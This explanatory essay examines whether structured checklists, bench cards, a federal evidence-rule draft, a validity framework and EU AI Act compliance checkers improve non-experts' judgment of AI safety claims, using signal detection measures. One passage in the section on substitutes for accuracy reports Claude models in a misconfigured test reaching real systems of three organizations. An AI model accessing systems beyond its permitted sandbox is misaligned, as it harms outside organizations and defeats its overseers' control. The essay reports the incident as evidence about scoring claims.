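# Whether structured checklists improve non-expert judgment of technical AI claims

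## The question and how an answer can be measured

On October 14, 2026, eight U.S. states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws. Much of what they allege concerns harm to children and other users, but they also say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If one of these cases goes to trial, a state judge who did not run the safety tests, could not repeat them, and has probably never trained a model may have to decide whether to rely on the company's statement that a model passed. Some of the demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate the models' alignment with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged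 ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge would then have the harder task of deciding what counts as a demonstration.

People in this position increasingly receive structured aids, which are written procedures for deciding which questions to ask about a claim or how to combine the answers. The most familiar form is the checklist, a fixed list of items to answer or tick. Judges also have bench books, which are reference manuals, and bench cards, which are one- or two-page versions for use during a hearing. People who use these aids may judge more accurately, or they may simply reject more claims, including good ones. They may also become more confident without changing their judgments.

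### The judges and the claims

A non-expert is a person who must judge a technical claim without training in the field it comes from. Non-experts may know a great deal about other fields, as a judge may about law or an official about public health. Jurors are also non-experts in this sense, and so are many officials who must read what AI developers disclose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, makes that reading part of government's work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains that the law relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early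 may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Officials can do damage by believing claims too easily or by doubting them too easily.

Non-experts have to make different kinds of judgments. A risk assessment, for example, describes what harm a model could do and how likely that harm is. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing such assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so. A non-expert can notice that an assessment is missing much more easily than they can tell whether a published one is right.

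An audit result is what an outside party reports after examining a model or its developer. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had given staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to its internal tools. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) explains that METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in categories it defines.

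A safety claim is a claim that a system is safe enough for some use. "The model passed its safety tests" is usually such a claim, because the speaker wants the listener to infer that the model is safe. That inference can be wrong even when the tests were good. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief, finds the same weakness in claims about what models can do, where companies test a narrow task, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim a broad ability, such as reasoning. The fullest form of a safety claim is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to British nuclear regulation in 1965. In the engineering tradition it describes, a safety case rests on a risk assessment, so a judge who accepts the safety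 claim also accepts that assessment, perhaps without having read it.

### Reminders and judgments

Checklists earned their reputation in flying and surgery, and designers of reasoning aids rely on it. *Individuals vs. BARD*, a test of an online system for structured reasoning, cites the success of checklists in both fields before describing how the designers built the idea into the system. That success is weaker evidence for reasoning aids than it looks, because a preflight list works by keeping a trained crew from forgetting things they already know how to do. Scriven (2000), in *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, gives the example of an instrument that reads accurately only if someone has first set it to zero.

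A checklist for judging a claim must do more than prevent forgotten steps. An item such as "Did the tests cover the conditions in which people will use the model?" will remind a judge to ask, but the judge must still tell a good answer from a bad one. *Checking all the boxes* (Alfred, Barg-Walkow and colleagues, 2024), a review of medical checklists, explains that a cue as short as "stabilise blood pressure" is enough for a doctor who knows the procedure, because it prompts recall of the steps. The same doctor would need more detail for an unfamiliar procedure. Alfred and colleagues do think that lists of criteria can help people in unfamiliar situations, who have no criteria in memory. Their guidance is based on earlier literature, clinical experience and experts' feedback, not on an experiment. Still, it is reason enough to set the surgical and aviation results aside, because a list's success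 in preventing forgotten steps in an operating room is little evidence that another list would help a judge see through a weak safety claim.

Judgment aids differ in how much of the judging they leave to the reader. With a list of questions, such as Stanford HAI's framework, the reader still has to weigh the answers. The framework's questions are what exactly the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match.

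A scoring scheme weighs the criteria by arithmetic. In the common version that Scriven describes, each criterion has a weight, say from 1 to 5, each candidate gets a mark from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the verdict is the sum of the weights times the marks. Scriven calls this procedure invalid, and an invented example shows one way it can go wrong. Suppose test coverage has a weight of 5, outside review 3 and clear writing 2. A report with marks of 7, 5 and 5 scores 60. A report with marks of 2, 10 and 10 also scores 60, though it should probably fail outright because its tests barely touched the risk in question.

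A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. Medics use such trees to choose treatments. In a tree, one serious flaw can be enough to reject a claim, whereas in a summed score other answers can offset it. But if every "no" leads to rejection, adding questions can only reduce the number of claims accepted, including sound ones.

The choice of items matters in any form of checklist. Scriven separates criteria, which are part of what makes a thing good, from indicators, which only tend to accompany quality. For a watch, accuracy is a criterion and the name Rolex is an indicator, in his view a poor one. He warns that once people learn that an evaluator relies on an indicator, they find ingenious ways to fake it. "The report names an outside reviewer" is an indicator, and it is a tempting checklist item because a non-expert can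 check it.

### One hundred claims

Suppose a reader must accept or reject 100 claims that AI systems passed adequate safety tests. Fifty are sound, meaning the evidence supports them, and fifty are flawed. Without help, the reader accepts 80% of the sound claims and 60% of the flawed ones. The reader therefore correctly accepts 40 claims and correctly rejects 20, for a total of 60 right out of 100.

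Suppose a checklist only makes the reader more suspicious, so that they accept 50% of the sound claims and 30% of the flawed ones. They now accept 15 flawed claims instead of 30, and a sponsor who counted only those would conclude that the checklist worked. But the reader also rejects 25 sound claims instead of 10, so they are still right about 60 of the 100 claims. A checklist that improves discrimination would leave acceptance of sound claims at 80% and cut acceptance of flawed ones to 30%. The reader would then be right about 75 claims.

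Sensitivity is how well a person tells sound claims from flawed ones, and skepticism is a general tendency to reject claims, whether sound or flawed. (In medicine, sensitivity has a narrower meaning, the share of sick patients that a test catches.) The standard way to separate the two is signal detection theory, which *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains for psychologists. The theory assumes that each claim gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of soundness, and that the reader accepts the claim if the impression exceeds some cut-off. Sound claims make stronger impressions on average, but the impressions made by sound and flawed claims overlap. A checklist can increase sensitivity by making the two sets overlap less, or change only skepticism by moving the cut-off.

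The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of sound claims that the reader accepts, and F is the share of flawed claims that the reader accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.842, z(0.6) is 0.253 and z(0.3) is −0.524. A d' of 0 means the reader cannot tell sound claims from flawed ones. A second measure, c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2, locates the reader's cut-off for accepting a claim and is negative for a reader who leans toward accepting and positive for one who leans toward rejecting.

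| Reader | Sound claims accepted | Flawed claims accepted | Correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.842 − 0.253 = 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Checklist that breeds skepticism | 50% | 30% | 60% | 0 + 0.524 = 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Checklist that improves discrimination | 80% | 30% | 75% | 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37 | −0.16 |

The suspicious reader's d' is slightly lower than the unaided reader's, though both get 60% right, because z stretches differences near the ends of the scale. The gap is negligible, since the standard error of either figure is about 0.27 with 50 claims of each kind. Even the increase to 1.37 is about twice the standard error of the difference, so a study with one reader and 100 claims could barely detect a very large improvement.

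Percent correct has a further weakness, which is that it depends on the mix of claims. If 90 of the 100 claims were sound, the unaided reader would get 76 right and the suspicious one 52. If 90 were flawed, the scores would be 44 and 68. Skepticism pays when most claims are bad and costs when most are good, and no one knows the proportion among AI safety claims. The reader with better discrimination beats both of the others in either case, with 79 and 71 right. (The costs of the two errors matter too. An official who fears a catastrophe may reasonably want a stricter cut-off, but an official can be stricter without a checklist.)

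Misinformation research has a real example of the table's second row. *Bad News* is a browser game that teaches players the tricks of people who spread false stories. Early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards, and many took this as success. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, report that when two of them re-analyzed the data using signal detection theory, in all but two cases the game had made players more skeptical of headlines in general without helping them tell true from false. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, whose third study also used the game, reports almost equal rises in the detection of fake news (0.33 standard deviations) and in distrust (0.34), with no significant gain in overall discernment. A few later experiments did find gains in the ability to tell true from false,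 but only of 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations.

These results do not predict what a bench card will do, because the studies tested games rather than checklists and used headlines, which are far shorter than safety reports. They do show how easily researchers across a whole line of studies can mistake skepticism for skill. Some unaided readers may also be less trusting than the one in the example. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that people were on average somewhat better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true. An aid that makes already suspicious readers more suspicious would do more harm than the table suggests.

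The measure d' is independent of the cut-off only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no verdicts. Ratings make the test possible, so many studies ask people to rate how sound a claim seems on a scale and plot H against F for every possible cut-off. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

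### Confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. It matters because a judge who is 60% sure may ask for another expert, while one who is 90% sure may rule. The usual measure is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) noted that meteorologists had argued for half a century without agreeing on how to rate the quality of forecasts. For verdicts on claims, the score is the average of (p − x)² over all verdicts, where p is the reader's stated confidence in a verdict, from 0 to 1, and x is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

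A reader who is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If a checklist raises the stated confidence to 90% without changing the verdicts, the score becomes 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Someone who tossed a coin for every verdict and stated 50% confidence each time would score 0.25, which is better. Overconfidence can also hide part of a real improvement. A reader who is right 75% of the time scores 0.19 when stating 75% confidence and 0.21 when stating 90%, so the overconfidence cancels over two-fifths of the gain from better discrimination. Because the Brier score mixes discrimination with calibration, a study that reports it should also report a measure of discrimination such as d'.

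Confidence can rise without accuracy improving. In a randomized experiment with the same game, Basol and colleagues (2020) reported in *Good News about Bad News* that playing it increased people's confidence and their resistance to fake news. The re-analysis that Seabrooke and colleagues tabulate shows a clear shift toward skepticism in that experiment, but no significant change in discrimination between real and fake news.

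### Substitutes for accuracy

Many evaluations of structured aids don't measure accuracy. Some measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often people using the same aid on the same material reach the same rating. Agreement is valuable in a court, where similar cases should have similar outcomes. But it can come from a shared cut-off for giving a positive rating as easily as from shared insight. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists in the 1940s who classified the same X-rays differently, partly because some were readier than others to call an image positive. Two equally skilled readers can therefore disagree. A panel can also agree perfectly and be right only half the time, as it would if it rejected all 100 claims in the example.

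User satisfaction is even weaker evidence. A judge who rules on a safety claim seldom learns later whether the claim was sound, so a judge who calls a bench card helpful is reporting how the work felt. Thoroughness is also a poor measure, because a reader can tick every box and still miss the flaw that matters. It is more tempting than satisfaction because a completed form looks like diligence. Safety engineers call this risk "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues use for safety cases that become bureaucratic exercises and rubber-stamp a conclusion.

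Accuracy is also hard to score because often nobody yet knows the right answer. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's own testing. In a set of evaluations, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents date from April 2026, and Anthropic found them in late July. Researchers scoring readers in May would have marked them correct for believing that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. Claims about risk are even harder to score, because a model may cause no harm for a year even though its developer's argument was bad, and an unlikely harm may still happen.

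Researchers get around this by building known differences in quality into the evidence. Kovera and McAuliff gave judges descriptions of a study with particular flaws planted in it (*The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, 2000). Penrod and Cutler showed mock jurors versions of a videotaped trial that differed in conditions known to affect how reliable an eyewitness is (*Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, 1989). Neither design requires anyone to know whether a real expert or witness was right. The researchers only need to know that one version of the evidence is better than the other, because people with good judgment should respond to the difference.

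However, the result depends on which flaws the researchers planted. If the checklist names the planted flaw, the study shows only that people can find a flaw they are told to look for, and a real safety report may contain flaws that no list anticipated. The choice of test items can also produce an apparent effect where none exists. One of the two favorable results for *Bad News* came from a study of about 1,000 people in India, all of whom saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order. Across the whole group, neither discrimination nor skepticism changed.

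## Checklists now offered for judging AI claims

Planting known flaws in evidence would be a good way to test the aids that judges and officials now receive for AI claims. The publishers of the main aids report no such test when they present them, so the contents are the best guide to what the aids might do. Some items ask only whether a thing exists, such as an edit history or an outside review, and others ask whether it is good enough, which is much harder for a non-expert to tell. (Tools written mainly for trained reviewers, such as PROBAST+AI for prediction models and the checklists for safety cases, are a separate matter.)

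### Bench cards

U.S. state judges can use three bench cards from a consortium of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute. Two of the cards divide AI evidence by whether the party offering it admits that AI was involved. NCSC's *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* gives the disclosed enhancement of a photo or recording as an example. Evidence is "unacknowledged" when one party offers it as genuine and the other alleges that AI made or altered it. *Deepfakes on trial* (Runyon, 2025) describes a case of each kind. In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, the court excluded an AI-enhanced video as unreliable. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a California court rejected a challenge based on the vague possibility that a video was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI.

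According to NCSC's *AI-generated evidence*, the questions on these two cards cover the evidence's source, chain of custody (who has held it, and when), metadata (what a file records about its own origin) and verification. BGR's *AI Generated Evidence Is Finding Its Way Into Courtrooms* reports that the card for deciding whether AI produced a piece of evidence has nine questions, including how the party obtained the evidence, who has held it and what edits anyone has made. The card also encourages judges to get the metadata and a forensic check.

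A judge can ask about custody and edits without an expert, because courts deal with such matters every day and a witness can answer under oath. When checking metadata, a judge can notice that a file's date is later than the event it supposedly shows, but would need help to tell whether someone had altered the date. The forensic check is a request for an expert. Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo, told Runyon that courts can't yet rely on automated tools to detect fakes. NCSC advises that a neutral expert may be essential when the technology is complex or the authenticity unclear.

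In Runyon's article, Grossman also suggests three simpler questions for judges: whether the evidence seems suspiciously convenient, whether the original file or device has gone missing, and whether the explanation for its absence is hard to believe. Anyone can answer these, but the answers are indicators in Scriven's sense, since they only tend to accompany fakery. Honest people lose phones, and a careful forger can prepare a plausible story. Relying too heavily on these questions would also help people who falsely call genuine evidence fake, a tactic lawyers call the "liar's dividend". Grossman expects courts to encounter that tactic before deepfakes. If she is right, a card that only makes judges more suspicious could do harm from the start.

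The third card is for warrants, which judges often have to decide on quickly and without hearing from the other side. NCSC's *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* describes the card as guidance on the reliability, sufficiency and source of the information in an application, and mentions facial recognition as one complication. A judge can see from the application whether the police have any evidence besides a facial recognition match. The software's error rate on photos of similar quality is a technical question, and no opposing lawyer is present to raise it. Consulting an outside expert is also least practical in an emergency, so judges may depend on this card more than on the other two.

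Neither NCSC's descriptions of the cards nor Runyon's article reports a test of whether judges who use the cards rule more accurately. The cards also address only part of the problem, evidence that AI has produced or altered. In a lawsuit over a company's safety testing, both sides may agree that the test report is genuine but disagree about what it proves, and questions about custody and metadata would then be of little use. The acknowledged-evidence card is more relevant because it deals with material whose origin is undisputed.

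### The judges' manual and a stalled federal rule

A longer aid is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, from the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center. Its fourth edition includes a chapter called *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* by Baker and Hobart (2025), two law professors, one of whom is also a judge. They write that judges don't need to be coders or technologists, but "they need to know good questions to ask". They offer four sets of questions, then explain the technology so that judges can use the questions.

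The chapter first asks how people are using the model, or propose to use it, and whether its designers built it for that purpose. A judge can often answer these questions from the product's documentation. The chapter then asks whether the fact finder (the judge or jury deciding what happened) understands the system's strengths, limitations and risks. This question about calibration is awkward because someone who misunderstands a system may not know it.

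A third set of questions covers whether the AI application is authentic, relevant, reliable and material to the case, and whether using it is lawful. Judges are the experts on relevance and law. But asking them whether the application is reliable mostly restates the problem, and Baker and Hobart accept that a case may require expert testimony. The last set covers whether an algorithm, a human or both made any judicial decision, and whether the record allows an appeal. A court can establish these things for itself. In their introduction, Baker and Hobart say they hope the guide helps judges, but they cite no trial of it.

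Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires a party who presents an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, saw a gap where a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. The witness might be a police officer who only "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. Proposed Rule 707 would hold that output to the same standards as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

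The revised draft of May 2026 comes with a note that amounts to a checklist. It lists five matters that a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough, for example whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
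- whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why the system works.

A judge could find out without help whether records exist, whether an independent body has evaluated the system, and who has access. The terms "representative" and "sufficiently similar" are much harder to apply. For instance, a facial recognition system might do well on passport photos but badly on footage from a dim parking lot, and a judge may not know which differences between the two kinds of images matter.

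In public comments on the original proposal, some people wanted the rule always to require an expert, while others thought that evidence such as unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee's draft "ordinarily" requires an expert but, in exceptional circumstances, allows other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. Even then, the judge has to answer the technical question of whether the tests are convincing.

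The note also has a default that could increase skepticism without increasing sensitivity. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown that the method is reliable. An expert can overcome this default by explaining how the system was trained and showing that it makes few errors. Without such testimony, the default counts equally against accurate and inaccurate systems, and developers of large neural networks generally cannot fully explain a particular output. The committee's separate draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), guards against indiscriminate doubt by requiring a party who calls an item fake to first produce enough evidence to support that finding. Only then must the other side prove that the item is more likely than not authentic.

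Neither draft is in force. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's account, the comment period on Rule 707 ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought the original term "machine-generated" was too broad, and the committee narrowed it to artificial intelligence. In May it decided not to put the revised version out for another round of comment. The Standing Committee, its parent body, sent the rule back for more study in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

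The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the two rules are necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from the advocacy group LCJ. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that the federal proposal did not survive public comment. That is true of the original text, but the committee kept the revised draft for study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. The committee's report summarizes comments and describes plans to consult technologists, but it mentions no experiment in which judges applied the draft.

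### A guide for policymakers

The court aids mostly concern an AI system's output. The Stanford HAI policy brief concerns claims about the system itself, so it is closer to what an official faces when reading a safety report. Its three questions, about the claim, the test and the match between them, come from the longer framework paper it summarizes. The framework uses "validity" as educational testing does, to mean how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. The same score can therefore be valid evidence for a narrow claim but not for a broad one.

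A reader starts by deciding what kind of thing the claim is about. A criterion is something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. A construct is abstract, such as intelligence, and testers can only infer it. The reader then states the claim in full and reviews the evidence for it. That last step has five parts:

- Content validity asks whether the test covers all the relevant cases.
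- Criterion validity asks whether its results correlate with a standard that others have already validated.
- Construct validity asks whether it measures the intended ability, and not something else such as skill at taking tests.
- External validity asks whether the results generalize to other settings.
- Consequential validity asks about the real-world effects of interpreting and using the results in a given way.

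In the brief, Stanford HAI demonstrates the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. Stanford HAI considers three claims someone might make about a model with a high score. The claim that it can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences is mostly supported. The claim that it can answer specialized questions across scientific fields needs more evidence, for example from medicine or engineering and from open-ended questions. The claim that it has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported, because the test provides little evidence about reasoning outside science.

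Many officials could see the last mismatch without training once they were told to compare the claim with the test. This counts in the guide's favor, since sweeping claims are common. The middle claim is harder to judge, because the verdict depends on knowing how well skill in one science predicts skill in another. The brief describes its scoring of GPQA as subjective. It reports no test of whether other people would give the same scores, or whether policymakers judge claims more accurately with the guide than without it.

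### Applying the guide to a safety claim

In November 2026, Anthropic stated that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology. Stanford HAI says that its framework also works for claims about risk. With this claim, the danger is that people will infer too little ability from a low score, rather than too much from a high one as in the GPQA example. A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers did not find a way to bring it out, or because the test measured something else.

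The guide's questions differ in where an answer to each would have to come from.

| Question | What a public document could supply | What else a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | The wording of the verdict and of the threshold | Expertise, to judge whether the threshold is in a sensible place |
| What did the developer test? | The tests, the results and the version of the model | Access to records, to confirm that the tests ran as described |
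| Do the tests cover the relevant cases? | A list of the areas tested | Expertise to notice a missing area, and access to any withheld test questions |
| Do the results agree with a validated standard? | Any comparison with such a standard | Expertise, to judge the standard |
| Do the tests measure the ability in question? | The developer's reasons for thinking so | Expertise, and access to try the model in other ways |
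| Would the results hold in other settings? | The conditions of the tests | Expertise, and access to repeat the tests under other conditions |
| What are the effects of relying on the result? | The decisions that the developer based on it | Judgment about policy, which an official may well have |

The first two rows are the most useful to a non-expert. An official who writes out the full claim will see that it concerns a threshold the company set for itself, and that staying below it doesn't mean the model is safe. The official can also ask whether Anthropic means that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the tests didn't find it.

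The four rows from coverage to other settings connect the tests to the verdict, and all four require expertise. Three may also require access like that which Anthropic gave METR's staff in October. Some of that information may be unsuitable for publication, because a detailed test of dangerous knowledge can itself be dangerous. A company with a sound argument and a company with a flawed one could therefore publish equally detailed reports that leave the same questions open. An official might reject both claims for their open questions or accept both for their completed headings, without getting any better at telling them apart.

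### Compliance checkers for the EU AI Act

Some aids go further and give the user a verdict. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for others such as chatbots, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Small companies and individual developers often lack the legal training to work out which rules apply to them, and many free online tools now offer to do it. The user usually answers a questionnaire, and the tool returns a report. Here the user is checking their own claim that a system complies with the law.

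In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) searched for compliance checkers as a developer might, on Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for custom versions of ChatGPT. They found 45 and kept 12 that were publicly available and reasonably popular, performed an actual assessment, and followed the final text of the Act. One of the 12 had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, and the European Commission runs another.

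Eight of the tools are questionnaires, of which six are decision trees and two give every user the same questions. Two more are chatbots, and the last two analyze technical material such as a model's documentation or test results.

The researchers compared all 12 with 18 articles of the Act. The 12 cover the articles that set detailed duties much less than the articles that sort systems into categories.

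| Part of the Act | Checkers that cover it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk (Article 6) | 10 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 9 |
| Classification of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 51) | 9 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models (Article 53) | 7 |
| Data governance (Article 10) | 5 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | 5 |
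| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 4 |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | 3 |

The questionnaires do worst on Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of the technical duties for high-risk systems. None of the six decision trees covers any of these articles, and one of the two fixed questionnaires covers all but Article 15. Tao and colleagues explain that a few questions can establish whether a system screens job applicants, but not whether its data are good or its security adequate. Those judgments require evidence about datasets, logs and testing. The checkers therefore tend not to cover the questions an official would find difficult in a safety report. Several are offered only for classifying systems, however, and those that do so serve their purpose.

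The researchers wrote six scenarios, each aimed at a different part of the Act: emotion recognition in a workplace, software that screens job applications, a shop's chatbot, a provider of a general-purpose model, a spam filter, and a model used only for research. They ran each scenario through all eight checkers, which produced 48 reports. All eight checkers gave a risk level and listed obligations. Only four identified the user's role under the Act, such as provider or deployer, although many duties depend on it. Only two established whether the Act would treat the product as an AI model or an AI system. The average report length ranged from 46 words for one checker to 1,023 for another. The checker with the longest reports also gave a compliance score, and the researchers found no disclaimer on it.

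Tao and colleagues measured determinacy, meaning how directly a report states its conclusion, by counting the sentences that contained at least one hedging word or phrase from a list of 213. On average, 65% of sentences did. The figure is between 13% and 23% in collections of mostly scientific text, but they give that range only for scale, since the two kinds of writing have different purposes. Individual checkers ranged from 34% to 92%. The 92% figure is rough because that checker's reports averaged only about three sentences.

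A hedge can be correct, because the legal answer may depend on a fact that the tool doesn't have. The researchers object that the reports often don't specify which fact is missing or how it would change the answer. Direct wording doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The checker that hedged least, the TÜV Risk Navigator, made one of the clearest errors the study found. It classified any system with "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, without separating police use from private use. A user with a lawful system would have to give an inaccurate answer to get past that question.

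The reports were also weak on practical steps. Of the 220 sentences that contained words such as "must", "should" or "need", 168 were not instructions, and most of those stated a legal duty without saying how to carry it out. When the researchers also counted statements of duty as useful guidance, the share of sentences that did not qualify fell from 76% to 15%, so this result depends heavily on what one expects a checker to do.

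The evidence on reproducibility consists of two examples, both from chatbots. One checker built on ChatGPT wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The new answer was better, but the checker might also abandon a correct answer if a user wrongly objected. Tao and colleagues did not repeat such trials enough to estimate how often answers change, and they did not report a similar test of the questionnaires.

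The study also does not give an error rate. The researchers checked which articles each tool covered and described particular mistakes, but did not establish the legally correct answer for every report. Two annotators rated the tools and resolved disagreements by discussion, without calculating how often they initially agreed.

The study also had no lay users. The researchers, who knew the Act well, answered each checker's questions themselves using their own scenarios. A shop owner might not know what counts as biometric identification, or might misread a question in one checker that contains a double negative. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. The reports may therefore be better than those ordinary users get.

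Tao and colleagues warn that the checkers may create a "false sense of compliance". That is plausible, but they did not measure anyone's confidence or compare users' judgments with and without a checker. Their six scenarios would be a good start for such an experiment, since each was written to fit a particular category of the Act. Researchers could ask small-business owners to classify the scenarios with or without a checker and say how sure they are.

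## Why a checklist might raise accuracy, or only confidence

Until someone runs such an experiment, older research on judgment is the best guide to what the aids will do, and it is mixed. Psychologists have found that people combine evidence badly and that very simple rules combine it better, which suggests that checklists could help. But philosophers and legal scholars doubt that a non-expert can answer the questions on a technical list. Experiments have also found that people given more material become more confident without becoming much more accurate.

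### Simple rules for combining answers

A checklist can remind a reader what to ask, and it can also split a hard judgment into easier ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when a statistical formula combined them. The doctors had noticed useful features but lost that information when they combined them in their heads.

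Dawes thinks this is typical. People are good at choosing what to look at and at coding what they see, but bad at weighing unlike things against each other. An admissions officer may have to compare an applicant who has better test scores with one who has better grades, without knowing how well scores or grades predict success. The psychologist Paul Meehl had argued in 1954 that formulas do better than trained intuition at such tasks. Twenty-five years later, Dawes could find no study in which intuition predicted better than a formula when both used the same codable information.

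The formulas in Meehl's book used weights that statisticians had fitted to past cases. Dawes showed that the weights hardly matter. One can put every item on a common scale, with higher values always counting in favor, and add the items up with equal weights. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The middle column is for a formula that imitates the judges' own weighting but applies it the same way every time.

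| What people predicted | The judges | Formula imitating the judges | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of admitted students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

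The formula that imitates the judges beats them in every row, apparently because people apply their own policy unevenly. The fourth row is the weakest evidence, since the judges' figure comes from only 23 students. In a study of 60 firms, however, 43 bank loan officers did slightly better than the formulas that copied them, correctly predicting which firms would go bankrupt 74% of the time, though a reanalysis reversed that result. Predictions based on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone were right 80% of the time.

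However, a rule helps only people who use it. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked participants to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult the predictions of an equation that was right about 77% of the jurors. Sieck and Arkes attribute people's reluctance to rely on such equations partly to overconfidence in their own intuition.

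Dawes's results carry over to AI claims only in part. His method works when the items are good predictors and everyone knows which way each one points. Someone must also have coded them correctly, and in these studies the inputs were mostly test scores, grades and similar measurements. An official with a checklist has to produce the inputs. Equal weights also suit cases where strength on one item can make up for weakness on another, as with students. A safety report whose tests missed the main danger may have no such compensation, which is Scriven's complaint about summed scores. (Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique for intelligence analysts, has a different scoring rule that concentrates on evidence against each hypothesis.)

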